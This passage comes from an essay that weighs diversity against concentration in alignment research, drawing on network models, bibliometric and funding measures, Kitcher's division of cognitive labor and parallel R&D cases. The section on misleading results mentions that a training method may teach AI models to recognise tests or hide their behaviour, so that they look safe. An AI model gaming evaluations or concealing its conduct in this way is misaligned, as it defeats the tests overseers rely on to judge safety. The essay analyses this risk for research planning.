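Zollman simulated the model with groups of up to about ten researchers. In some groups everyone talked to everyone. Others formed a circle, and others formed a "wheel", which is a circle with one person who talks to everybody. The circle found the better method most often and the fully connected group least often, but the fully connected group was much faster. Zollman then tried every possible arrangement of up to six people. Fewer links generally made a group slower but more reliable. Four of the five most reliable six-person groups had so few links that removing any one of them would have split the group in two.

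The researchers in these simulations faced a very hard problem because the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher tried their preferred method 1,000 times per round, so a researcher using the new method would see it succeed less than 50% of the time in about 46% of rounds.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the circle's advantage shrank when the problem was easier. With ten researchers, it fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time. It disappeared at 52.5%, where only about one in twenty batches of 1,000 trials favors the worse method. Larger groups also gained less from the circle. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle found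 it in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

Sharing less helps only if the group is small, each batch of data is small, and the two methods are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They would rather have researchers share everything but demand more evidence before dropping a method, or have a few people keep working on that method.

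Alignment research may well be a hard problem in this sense, since many of its methods have only a few researchers and large experiments are expensive. But in Zollman's simulations, a group that settles on the wrong method loses only one success in every thousand attempts. In alignment, the worry is that researchers might be unable to tell which method is better even when the difference is large.

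### Followers and mavericks

Researchers also choose approaches by looking at what others are working on. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is an approach, and its height is the importance of what a scientist using that approach would discover. The grid is flat except for two hills.

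The model puts three kinds of scientist on a grid of squares that vary in height. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb whenever they can. "Followers" prefer neighboring squares that someone has already visited, if these are higher. "Mavericks" prefer unvisited squares.

Weisberg and Muldoon found that mavericks did very well and followers did very badly. A few mavericks also seemed to help the followers. When the researchers added 10 mavericks to 400 followers, the share of worthwhile approaches that the group explored rose from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that, if mavericks are expensive to support, the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

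Much of this was a programming mistake. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that it used "greater than or equal to" where the rules called for "greater than". On flat ground, where all squares are equal, this made the controls stand still 98% of the time. Lone followers stepped back and forth between the same two squares forever. Alexander and colleagues fixed the rules and ran the model again:

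| Ten scientists of one kind | Groups that found both peaks, original study | Groups that found both peaks, corrected rules |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% |
| Followers | 0% | 79% |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% |

The successful control groups now needed 107 steps on average, down from about 6,000 in the original study. Mavericks also no longer led followers to explore more. On their own, 100 followers explored 23% of the worthwhile approaches, and they explored 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The combined group explored more, but only because of what the mavericks found themselves.

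Alexander and colleagues conclude only that this model gives no reason to want variety. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built a different landscape model in which dividing the work between explorers and followers helps, with one restriction. Whether variety helps depends on the shape of the landscape and how scientists move across it, and nobody knows what the landscape of alignment research looks like.

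Mavericks can also overlook a good idea if the first person to try it misjudged it, which matters to anyone who wants to fund neglected ideas. Weisberg and Muldoon assumed that a scientist who visits a square always learns its true height. Alexander and colleagues point out that if the first visitor to a peak wrongly reports that it is flat, mavericks may avoid it for a very long time. The same could happen to an alignment method that one team tried badly and wrote off. Most researchers would think it unpromising, and those looking for untried ideas would pass over it because someone had already tried it.

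### Ways to keep alternatives alive

Stubborn researchers can preserve variety without anyone hiding results. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman gave some groups very strong starting beliefs, as if each researcher had already seen thousands of trials. The fully connected group then became the most reliable, because its members didn't give up early and still learned from everyone. But stubborn researchers arranged in a circle often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds, because they had too little information to overcome their starting beliefs.

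This gives some support to Kuhn's view that a field benefits when its scientists differ in how readily they give up on an approach. It also suggests that one source of variety is enough, and that two together can leave the field permanently divided.

In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) compare the mechanisms modellers have proposed and ask which ones a real scientific community could use.

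| Mechanism | How it preserves variety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limited communication | A misleading result reaches fewer people | Good results also reach fewer people |
| Stubbornness, or mild confirmation bias | Some people keep testing an unpopular method | Stronger forms split a field into lasting camps, and nobody can easily adjust people's psychology |
| Central funding | A funder reserves a small share of its money for less promising work | The funder must know what everyone is doing and which ideas count as less promising |
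| Partial lotteries | A funder rejects the weakest proposals and draws lots among most of the rest | Agreement comes more slowly |
| Researchers from more varied backgrounds | They bring different assumptions and are less likely to conform | The benefit in the models depends on people already conforming to or distrusting one another a little |

Wu and O'Connor reject limited communication as a general policy. They prefer central funding, because everyone can see all the results while a few people still work on the less popular methods. This comes closest to how a sensible gambler would play two slot machines with unknown odds, mostly using the one that has paid better but occasionally trying the other. They add that equipment and training make it hard for some laboratories to switch topics, so a funder may need to give long-term grants to those that work on unpopular ideas. It may also need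 to compensate these researchers for their lower chance of making a discovery that brings them credit.

Lotteries suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed and experts disagree about which ideas are promising. Alignment fits this description fairly well, except that its researchers may be short of time.

Wu and O'Connor see a use for temporary isolation. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced the first picture of a black hole, each made an image from the data by a different method before comparing results. One team's mistakes couldn't spread to the others, and because the teams hadn't influenced one another, the similarity of the four images was good evidence that they were accurate. An AI developer could do the same for safety audits with little extra effort by asking its teams to write down their conclusions before they talk.

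Continuing a dispute for too long also does harm. Doctors who test an inferior treatment give some patients worse care. Outsiders can exploit the uncertainty, as when tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

A single dominant project would have the central control over funding that Wu and O'Connor's preferred remedy requires, but it could also use that control to cut off funding for every alternative at once.

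### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

These are all models, and they are hard to test on real fields because nobody can rerun a field's history with different people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) partly makes up for this by comparing the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

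After a leading scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The newcomers drew on a different body of earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the scientists who died had been editing journals or sitting on grant committees at the time, so most can't have been using such positions to keep rivals out. It seems more likely that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field.

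This suggests that real fields do become narrower than they should be, but for a different reason from the one in Zollman's model. The outsiders stayed away while a respected person dominated the subject, not because they had seen unlucky results. The study doesn't show that the scientists who died were wrong about anything, and a highly cited paper isn't necessarily correct.

The 8.6% increase was modest, and it depended on scientists who already had jobs and laboratories elsewhere and could move into the field. If one organisation employed nearly everyone who could do alignment research on advanced models, a change of leadership there might not bring in many newcomers with different ideas.

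### When encouraging results are misleading

Zollman's model fits alignment worst in its assumption that a better method does better in experiments on average. Individual results in the model vary by chance, but enough data will reveal the better method. An alignment method, however, can do well in tests for the wrong reason, for instance because it teaches an AI model to recognise tests or to hide what it is doing.

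Changing the example of the four researchers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a new training method is worse than the old one at making models safe, but good at making them look safe, so that 60% of its test results are encouraging. The researchers believe that a better method would get encouraging results 60% of the time, and a worse one 40% of the time. Each encouraging result therefore multiplies their odds in favour of the method by 1.5, and each discouraging one multiplies them by two thirds. After 60 encouraging results and 40 discouraging ones, a researcher who was initially 50% confident that the method is better will be 99.97% confident.

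If everyone relies on the same misleading test, sharing fewer results would only delay the wrong conclusion. Stubborn researchers would hold out longer but eventually reach it too, since all the evidence they see points that way. Transient diversity protects a community from unlucky results, but someone has to use a different test to protect it from a misleading one. For example, running the same scenarios thousands more times wouldn't settle the dispute about Claude Mythos 5.1.

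Wu and O'Connor note that in the models, each success or failure is easy to observe and compare, while real scientists often disagree about what a piece of evidence means. So a funder, too, may rely on a misleading test and reserve money for the wrong approaches.

Zollman's 2007 model could be too pessimistic about alignment because it assumes that work on the old method reveals nothing about the new one. Alignment researchers often do learn about one method by using another. For example, they learned through interpretability research that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. Evidence about an unpopular approach can therefore keep arriving after most people have left it, which makes a permanent mistake less likely.

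On the other hand, the model treats each method separately. Wu and O'Connor describe a drug that doctors stop studying because it is worse than its rival, even though it would have been excellent in combination with a third treatment. Debate and representation engineering, which Dung and Mai want researchers to combine, could be such a pair. Researchers who tested each one alone and kept only the better one would never learn how well they work together.

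The models also don't include a deadline. Medical researchers took about 25 years after Palmer's study to look seriously at bacteria again, and alignment researchers may not have that long to correct a mistake.

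## How concentrated is alignment research today?

A field can settle on one approach without anyone deciding that it should. To tell whether alignment research has, we need to measure how researchers divide their effort among approaches. The result depends heavily on whether we count papers, people or money, and on how we classify the approaches.

### Shares and effective numbers

Suppose a field has three approaches, with 50%, 30% and 20% of its papers. The share of the largest approach is the simplest measure of concentration, but it ignores how the rest is divided. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, adds up the squares of all the shares:

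0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

The concentration index is 0.38, which is the chance that two papers picked at random, with replacement, come from the same approach. If n approaches had equal numbers of papers, the index would be 1/n, so the effective number of approaches is 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain we are about which approach a randomly chosen paper belongs to. We multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign:

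−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

With n equal approaches the entropy would be ln n, so the effective number is e raised to the power 1.03, or about 2.8.

Entropy gives more weight to small approaches than the Herfindahl index does. If one approach has 90% of the papers and ten others have 1% each, the effective number of approaches is 1.2 by the Herfindahl index and 1.7 by entropy. People will prefer entropy if they think a tiny team might find a flaw everyone else has missed, and the Herfindahl index if they think such teams are usually too small to get results.

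A serious weakness of both measures is that anyone can make a field look more diverse by using finer categories. If we split the largest approach in the example into two halves of 25%, the Herfindahl index falls to 0.255 and the effective number rises from 2.6 to 3.9, although nobody has changed what they are working on. Splitting a share into parts a and b always lowers the index by 2ab, because it replaces (a + b)² with a² + b². Every split also raises entropy.

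Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and one solution is to allow for how similar the categories are. Let pᵢ be the share of approach i, and let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between approaches i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Then:

effective number = 1 / (sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × sᵢⱼ over all pairs)

The sum includes each approach paired with itself, at a similarity of 1, and counts each pair of different approaches twice. If the two halves in the example have a similarity of 0.8, the sum is 0.355 and the effective number is 2.8. If they are identical, the effective number goes back to 2.6, so splitting an approach into identical halves no longer changes the result.

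When n approaches have equal shares and every pair has similarity ρ, this formula becomes n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which is also the formula for the effective number of independent opinions. So for blind spots, similarity should be measured by how strongly the approaches' errors are correlated. Nobody has measured that correlation for alignment research as a whole.

### Counting papers in the 2025 catalogue

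Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has 772 listings of papers and posts under 74 agendas, if we count every heading with its own list. The largest agenda, with 57 listings (7.4%), is a miscellaneous group of red-teaming studies, in which researchers attack models or provoke them into misbehaving. The next largest are sparse coding, the work on sparse autoencoders, with 44 listings, and tests of what models can do, with 34.

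The squares of the 74 counts add up to 14,242. Dividing this sum by 772² gives a Herfindahl index of 0.024 and an effective number of 42. The effective number is 56 when calculated from entropy. Alignment research looks very diverse on these figures.

If we merge the agendas into seven broad families, it looks much less so:

| Family | Listings | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, steering and monitoring models from the outside | 222 | 28.8% | 0.0827 |
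| Interpretability | 202 | 26.2% | 0.0685 |
| Evaluations | 183 | 23.7% | 0.0562 |
| Theory | 65 | 8.4% | 0.0071 |
| Problems involving many AIs or many people | 62 | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 | 3.2% | 0.0010 |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 1.7% | 0.0003 |
| Total | 772 | 100% | 0.2222 |

The effective number is now 4.5 by the Herfindahl index and 5.2 by entropy. Neither set of categories is the correct one. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also sorts the same agendas by the problem they address, listing 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values but only six for AI systems' resistance to correction.

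Similarity weighting lets us use both sets of categories at once, though we have to guess the similarities. Suppose two agendas have a similarity of 0.5 if they are in the same family and 0 if they are not. The effective number is then about 8. Raising the similarity between families to 0.1 lowers it to 5. Even a slight overlap between families lowers the number this much because most pairs of papers come from different families.

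### Counting people

Papers are a poor guide to where people work. Arb Research estimates staff as well as listing outputs, and the two can be far apart:

| Agenda | Listings | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (nudging a model towards better output) | 18 | More than 500 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a finished model) | 6 | 100 or more |
| Reverse engineering (working out a network's internal algorithms) | 33 | 100–200 |
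| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Control (getting useful work from a model that may be hostile) | 22 | 5–50 |

Sparse coding has more than twice as many listings as iterative alignment but at most a fifth of the staff. Most people doing iterative alignment work on companies' post-training teams, which mainly produce models rather than papers.

Research looks more concentrated when measured by staff than by listings. For 23 agendas with staff estimates, most of them about training, monitoring or interpreting models, the effective number is 13.6 by listings but 6.5 by staff. The staff figure uses the midpoint of each range, or the minimum where Arb Research gives only a minimum. It falls to 3.5 if iterative alignment employs 1,000 people. These estimates are very rough, and Arb Research qualifies its figure of 500 with "in some sense". Post-training teams also work on making models more useful,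 so it is hard to say how much of their time is alignment research.

About 620 full-time staff worked on technical safety at 68 organisations, up from about 300 in 2022, according to a separate count from September 2025. The count included only 15 people at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, so it must have left out nearly everyone who does iterative alignment. Each organisation was assigned to a single category, and about a third of the staff were under "miscellaneous". The count is therefore useful for showing that the field has grown, but not for measuring how many approaches there are. Critics pointed out that it missed many Chinese groups and researchers who work on safety outside safety organisations.

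Alignment is still a small part of what leading AI companies do. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five such companies.

### How far to trust the catalogue

Arb Research calls its review "shallow" because its staff spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. Its lists include only a selection of the work. According to *Methodology*, the team searched for papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, followed about 120 known safety researchers, and read the main forums. The review could easily miss someone who works on a relevant problem but uses different words and has no connection to the field, which makes the field look more uniform than it is.

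Other features of the catalogue make it look more varied. Papers can appear under several agendas, and one OpenAI paper on the internal features behind a model's "personas" counts three times toward the total of 772. The team also left out most work on misuse and policy, and found it hard to include early work not yet written up as a paper.

Readers also found errors. Someone from AE Studio reported that the entry on the company's "neglected approaches" agenda gave three outputs the wrong titles, apparently invented by a language model, and cited a critique that didn't exist. The entry now has different titles and no critique. It still lists three outputs, so the mistake doesn't affect the calculation, but the reader wondered how many other entries had similar problems.

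The catalogue can't show whether the field is becoming more concentrated, because its categories changed between editions. The team also looked harder in 2025, which partly explains why the number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800.

### Changes since 2020

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people, is a better source for changes over time. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

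Over those years, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, and agent foundations, which studies the mathematics of goals and decisions, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Work on attacking models, defending them, training them to behave and testing them for threats rose from 18% to 60%.

The early percentages rest on very few papers, and Silva marks them as unstable. Agent foundations accounted for six of 34 papers (17.6%) in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 (0.6%) in 2025. Its output at these conferences stayed about the same, and its share fell because the total grew. Many of its researchers also publish on forums, which Silva's data exclude. Arb Research lists ten outputs for agent foundations in roughly the same year, and 65 for theory as a whole.

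Safety research became less concentrated as measured by the Herfindahl index. In 2020, interpretability and agent foundations alone contributed 0.34 to the index, so the effective number of Silva's seven groups was at most 2.9. For the whole period from 2020 to 2025, which 2025 dominates, it was 4.1. But the groups that grew all test or adjust existing models, while the group whose share fell almost to zero is one of the least like the others. A measure weighted by the similarity between groups would show a smaller gain in diversity and might show a loss.

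The papers are also much more alike in their methods than in their subjects. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while about 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. If automated metrics miss some kind of error, almost every group could miss it, whatever its subject. However, Silva classified the papers only by their abstracts, so some may include checks that the abstracts don't mention.

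### The division between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers, who mostly study discrimination, privacy and accountability, might notice errors that safety researchers miss. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often the two groups work together. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and linked authors who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same field, far more than when they shuffled the field labels at random. When they linked papers that shared an author, 71.2% of the links were within the same field. More than 85% of the connections between the two fields came from 5% of the papers.

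This division is a different problem from concentration. Two isolated communities can preserve two approaches, but neither learns much from the other's discoveries. The division is also less sharp in the topics people write about. Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

Silva gives an example of what safety researchers may be missing. In several papers, researchers found that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are meant to make models safer, harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. They presented these findings as ethics research. None of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study mentions Black communities in its abstract. This fits the definition of a blind spot fairly well, because the safety technique itself causes the harm, and testing whether the model avoids toxic language wouldn't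 reveal it. But Silva classifies most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety, which partly explains why these communities are absent from the safety abstracts.

How many papers count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. Silva compared the two studies and found 1,882 papers in both that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Silva classified only 27% of them as safety and most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning.

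### What companies study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Of all the companies' papers on generative AI, only 4% dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

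This matters because some errors appear only after a model is released. The companies have records of how people use their models, and outside researchers mostly don't. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons not to publish what they learn from those records. If so, companies may already know about some of these errors, which would then be blind spots only for everyone else.

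The companies also have more influence than their number of papers suggests. For the eleven institutions' papers on generative AI of all kinds, the Herfindahl index gives an effective number of institutions of 7.6 by papers and 5.9 by citations. Google DeepMind alone has 35% of the citations. The dataset understates OpenAI's citations because it omits the company's main paper on training models with human feedback, which has been cited about 13,000 times. Researchers who read and cite the same few companies are likely to pick up the same assumptions, even if they work elsewhere.

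### Who pays for it

Funding is more concentrated than papers or people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
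| Coefficient Giving | $409m (72%) | $1,000m (54%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m (13%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m (11%) | $200m (11%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m (6%) | $64m (3%) |
| All others listed | $62m (11%) | $338m (18%) |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |
| Effective number of funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Funding therefore seems to be growing quickly and becoming less concentrated. Much of the change depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its grants in this area. Without it, the effective number of funders for 2026 would be 2.4. Manifund also warns that some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general.

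The listed funders are not all independent of one another. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. In July 2026, Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million to Irving's organisation, Resolution, which is slightly more than all the other listed funders together gave in 2025.

One funder can support many approaches. In Arb Research's catalogue, Coefficient is among the funders of at least eleven agendas, including interpretability, unlearning and the design of AI assistants that learn what people want. But these agendas all depend on one organisation's judgement, and could lose support together if it changed its mind. The funding figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, so they reveal little about iterative alignment, which most of these companies fund themselves.

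### Is alignment research a monoculture?

Irving sees the concentration of alignment work on a handful of approaches as a reason for hope as well as concern. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving argues that people have tried so few angles that a new one is more likely to transform the subject than it would be in a mature field. Public-key cryptography, for example, grew out of a few ideas about operations that are easy to perform and hard to reverse. The figures are compatible with Irving's description if we group agendas broadly or count staff, but they don't support it if we treat all 74 agendas as separate approaches.

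An older complaint from some critics is that newcomers to the field have to absorb the same few writings before anyone takes them seriously, chiefly Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Even people who disagree with these writings may start from the same picture of the problem, and so make correlated mistakes.

Some people in the field deny that it is a monoculture. One researcher disliked MIRI's approach, began working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, and brought different tools from numerical computing. Others say that most active researchers know these arguments but accept only parts of them. The catalogue partly supports them, since its agendas rest on quite different assumptions about how hard alignment will be. For example, Arb Research classifies control as preparing for the worst case and sparse coding as addressing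 the average case.

Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different things. People can disagree about Bostrom's arguments and still use the same automated benchmarks, and they can share a reading list but develop very different methods. A survey of researchers' backgrounds would help assess the complaint about newcomers, but it wouldn't show whether researchers' methods miss the same errors.

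AI companies could provide better data on effort by publishing how much staff time and computing power they give to each line of alignment research, including work that never becomes a paper. Several people could then independently sort the same projects into approaches, which would show how much the effective number of approaches depends on who does the sorting.

To measure similarity, researchers would need to compare errors, for example by planting flaws in models and recording which flaws each approach's teams miss. The correlations between the teams' misses could then replace the guessed similarities in the formula. By that measure, a field with five equally large approaches whose errors were correlated at 0.1 would be more diverse than a field with twenty whose errors were correlated at 0.4.

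## When is it better to concentrate on one approach?

Spreading researchers across approaches wastes their effort if one approach is far better than the others, or if no approach produces anything until a lot of people work on it. So knowing how concentrated a field is doesn't tell us how concentrated it should be. Kuhn mentioned calculating how many scientists to assign to each theory, but only as an absurdity, and Kitcher later did the calculation in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

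### Ten teams and two approaches

Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess at structures and build models of them. X-rays give each chemist a better chance of success, so they all use X-rays. They never succeed, because only model-building would have worked. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community would have done better if some had chosen the less promising method.

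How many should have done so depends on how much each extra person adds. Suppose ten teams can work on approach A or approach B, and that with n teams the approaches succeed with these probabilities:

A: 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ)

B: 0.4(1 − 0.7ⁿ)

With unlimited effort, A would have a 60% chance of success and B a 40% chance. Each team added to an approach closes 30% of the remaining gap between its current chance of success and that maximum. If all ten teams work on A, they succeed with probability 0.58. If six work on A and four on B, A succeeds with probability 0.53 and B with probability 0.30. If the two outcomes are independent, both approaches fail with probability 0.47 × 0.70 = 0.33, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.67.

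The split does better because the last few teams on A add little. The tenth team raises A's chance of success by only 0.7 percentage points. Moving that team to B would raise the overall chance of success by about five points. Even if B had only a 6% chance of success with unlimited effort, assigning one team to it would be just about worthwhile.

Kitcher's own formula assumes that the two approaches can't both succeed, which simplifies the algebra. If N is the number of teams, p₁ and p₂ are the chances with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly both approaches respond to extra work, the best number of teams for the first approach is:

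n = [kN + ln(p₁/p₂)] / 2k

In the example, k is 0.357, which gives n = 5.6, so six and four is still the best split. The best split becomes more even as the workforce grows and less even as the difference in promise grows. With ten teams, A would have to be about 35 times as promising as B before all of them should work on A.

### When small teams achieve nothing

In these formulas, the first team to try an approach is the most useful one. But some approaches may need a minimum number of teams to work. Suppose A and B each need at least eight teams, and with that many, A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Ten teams then have a 60% chance of success if they all work on A, and no chance if they split evenly.

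Kitcher used a gentler curve for critical mass, p(3x² − 2x³), where x is the number of teams as a fraction of the number needed for full strength. The curve rises slowly at first as teams are added, then faster, and then levels off.

| Teams on A and B | First teams help most | Nothing below eight teams | Gradual curve, full strength at eight teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58.3% | 60% | 60% |
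| 8 and 2 | 65.4% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 7 and 3 | 66.9% | 0% | 62.8% |
| 6 and 4 | 67.2% | 0% | 60.5% |
| 5 and 5 | 66.6% | 0% | 57.1% |

So a threshold has to be quite sharp before it makes a second approach worthless. On the gradual curve, three teams on B still raise the overall chance of success a little. But if an approach reaches full strength only when all ten teams work on it, Kitcher shows that everyone should work on the better one.

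A bigger workforce weakens this argument for concentration. With sixteen teams, each approach could have the eight it needs, and the chance of success would rise to 76%. The teams might never split between the approaches, though, because one team that switches from A to B achieves nothing by itself. Kitcher's remedy is to have laboratory heads who can take a whole group with them when they change their minds.

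Ambition can also help spread teams across approaches. Suppose a successful approach earns a prize, and each team that worked on it is equally likely to win. Teams then have a reason to avoid a crowded approach. With the first pair of formulas, seven teams would settle on one approach and three on the other, which is nearly as good as the best split.

### How strong does the evidence have to be?

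Kitcher also considers two rival theories, only one of which is true. Let q₁ and q₂ be their probabilities of being true, and let p be the chance that a true theory will overcome its remaining problems if enough people work on it. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides and this settles the question, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing is better when:

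p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If p is 0.8 and u₂ is 80% of u₁, the community should split its work between theories until it is about 82% confident in one of them. If p or u₂ is smaller, it should concentrate on one theory sooner.

Other conditions can favour concentration too, but most of them have exceptions.

| Condition | Why it favours concentration | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| High thresholds or fixed costs | Several small efforts may all fail | The project can afford to get several approaches past the threshold |
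| Strong evidence for one approach | Work on its rivals is likely to fail | The evidence comes from easier problems than the ones ahead |
| Scarce expertise | Few people could make progress on a second approach | People from other fields could work on it |
| A short deadline | An undeveloped rival won't be ready in time | There is no time to try approaches one after another |
| Fast and honest feedback | The project soon finds out if it chose badly | The feedback is fast but misleading |
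| Rivals that fail together | A second approach adds little protection | Another rival fails under different conditions |
| Easy switching | The project can try something else later | Nobody has kept the alternative alive |

The sixth condition can reverse the result for the ten teams. If the successes of A and B are correlated above about 0.39, splitting the teams six and four does worse than putting them all on A.

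### In parallel or one at a time?

A project that concentrates on one approach now can still try another later. The economist Richard Nelson studied the choice between one approach and several for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found that parallel development makes most sense when the desired advance is large, the best option is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

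Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, returns to an example from Nelson (1961). The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of building one and starting another only if the first is disappointing.

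| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs another $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Committing to one design from the start costs more and takes longer than building two at once. Trying designs one after another costs the least but takes the longest. It is the best of the four strategies if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars; above that, the Air Force should build several designs at once.

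A short deadline is often a reason to pursue a variety of approaches. This doesn't apply to an approach that couldn't be ready in time however much money it got.

Scherer found earlier that a mixture can be cheaper than spreading attempts evenly over time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the goal is a 95% chance overall, the cheapest schedule over six periods is 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 attempts. The project stops as soon as an attempt succeeds, so it often avoids paying for the later ones.

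### Two ways to build a bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began with several approaches, although it had some good reasons to concentrate on one. Its plants were enormously expensive, and the US government feared that Germany would get a bomb first. According to Scherer, American authorities initially supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each at an expected cost of about $100 million.

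The leaders of the Manhattan Project pursued five methods in parallel because they couldn't tell which would work. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a May 1942 letter from James Conant, one of those leaders. All five methods looked equally promising, and Conant warned that anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". His caution was justified. Centrifuges had been one of the two favourites for separating uranium in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and the government cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later.

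The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, divided its staff less evenly. Its first priority was a "gun" that would fire one piece of plutonium at another. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, although the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, knew it wouldn't be ready during the war.

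By July 1944, measurements on reactor-produced plutonium had shown that a gun-type bomb would never work with it. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks, and the laboratory tested an implosion bomb a year later.

This was closer to concentrating on one approach with a backup than to splitting effort evenly. The implosion group was too small to build a bomb by itself, so it would have had no value in a simple threshold model, but in practice it gave the laboratory an alternative to switch to. Oppenheimer also took care to make the switch reversible. For the first month, the laboratory was to wind down its plutonium gun work in a way that would let it restart without losing more than a month.

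The leaders also found that they could sometimes combine methods instead of choosing between them. They had discarded thermal diffusion, one way of separating uranium, because it looked less promising than the others. In 1944 they brought it back and fed the slightly enriched uranium it produced into another separation plant. Lenfle points out that this was easy because every method produced the same thing, uranium at some level of enrichment.

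The Manhattan Project is a famous success that had almost unlimited resources, so it can't show how often parallel work is worth the money. RAND's researchers concluded that the benefit of adding another parallel attempt falls rapidly after the first three or four.

### Several vaccines at once

In 2020 the US government had to decide how many Covid-19 vaccines to support. Marginal Revolution's *Operation Warp Speed Needs to Go to Warp 10* (2020) argued that the government's five candidates were too few and not diverse enough. The post describes a model based on data about more than 100 candidates, in which the government needed to support 15 to 20 for an 80–90% chance of at least one success. Those candidates also had to use different technologies, because if one vaccine fails, another based on the same technology will probably fail too.

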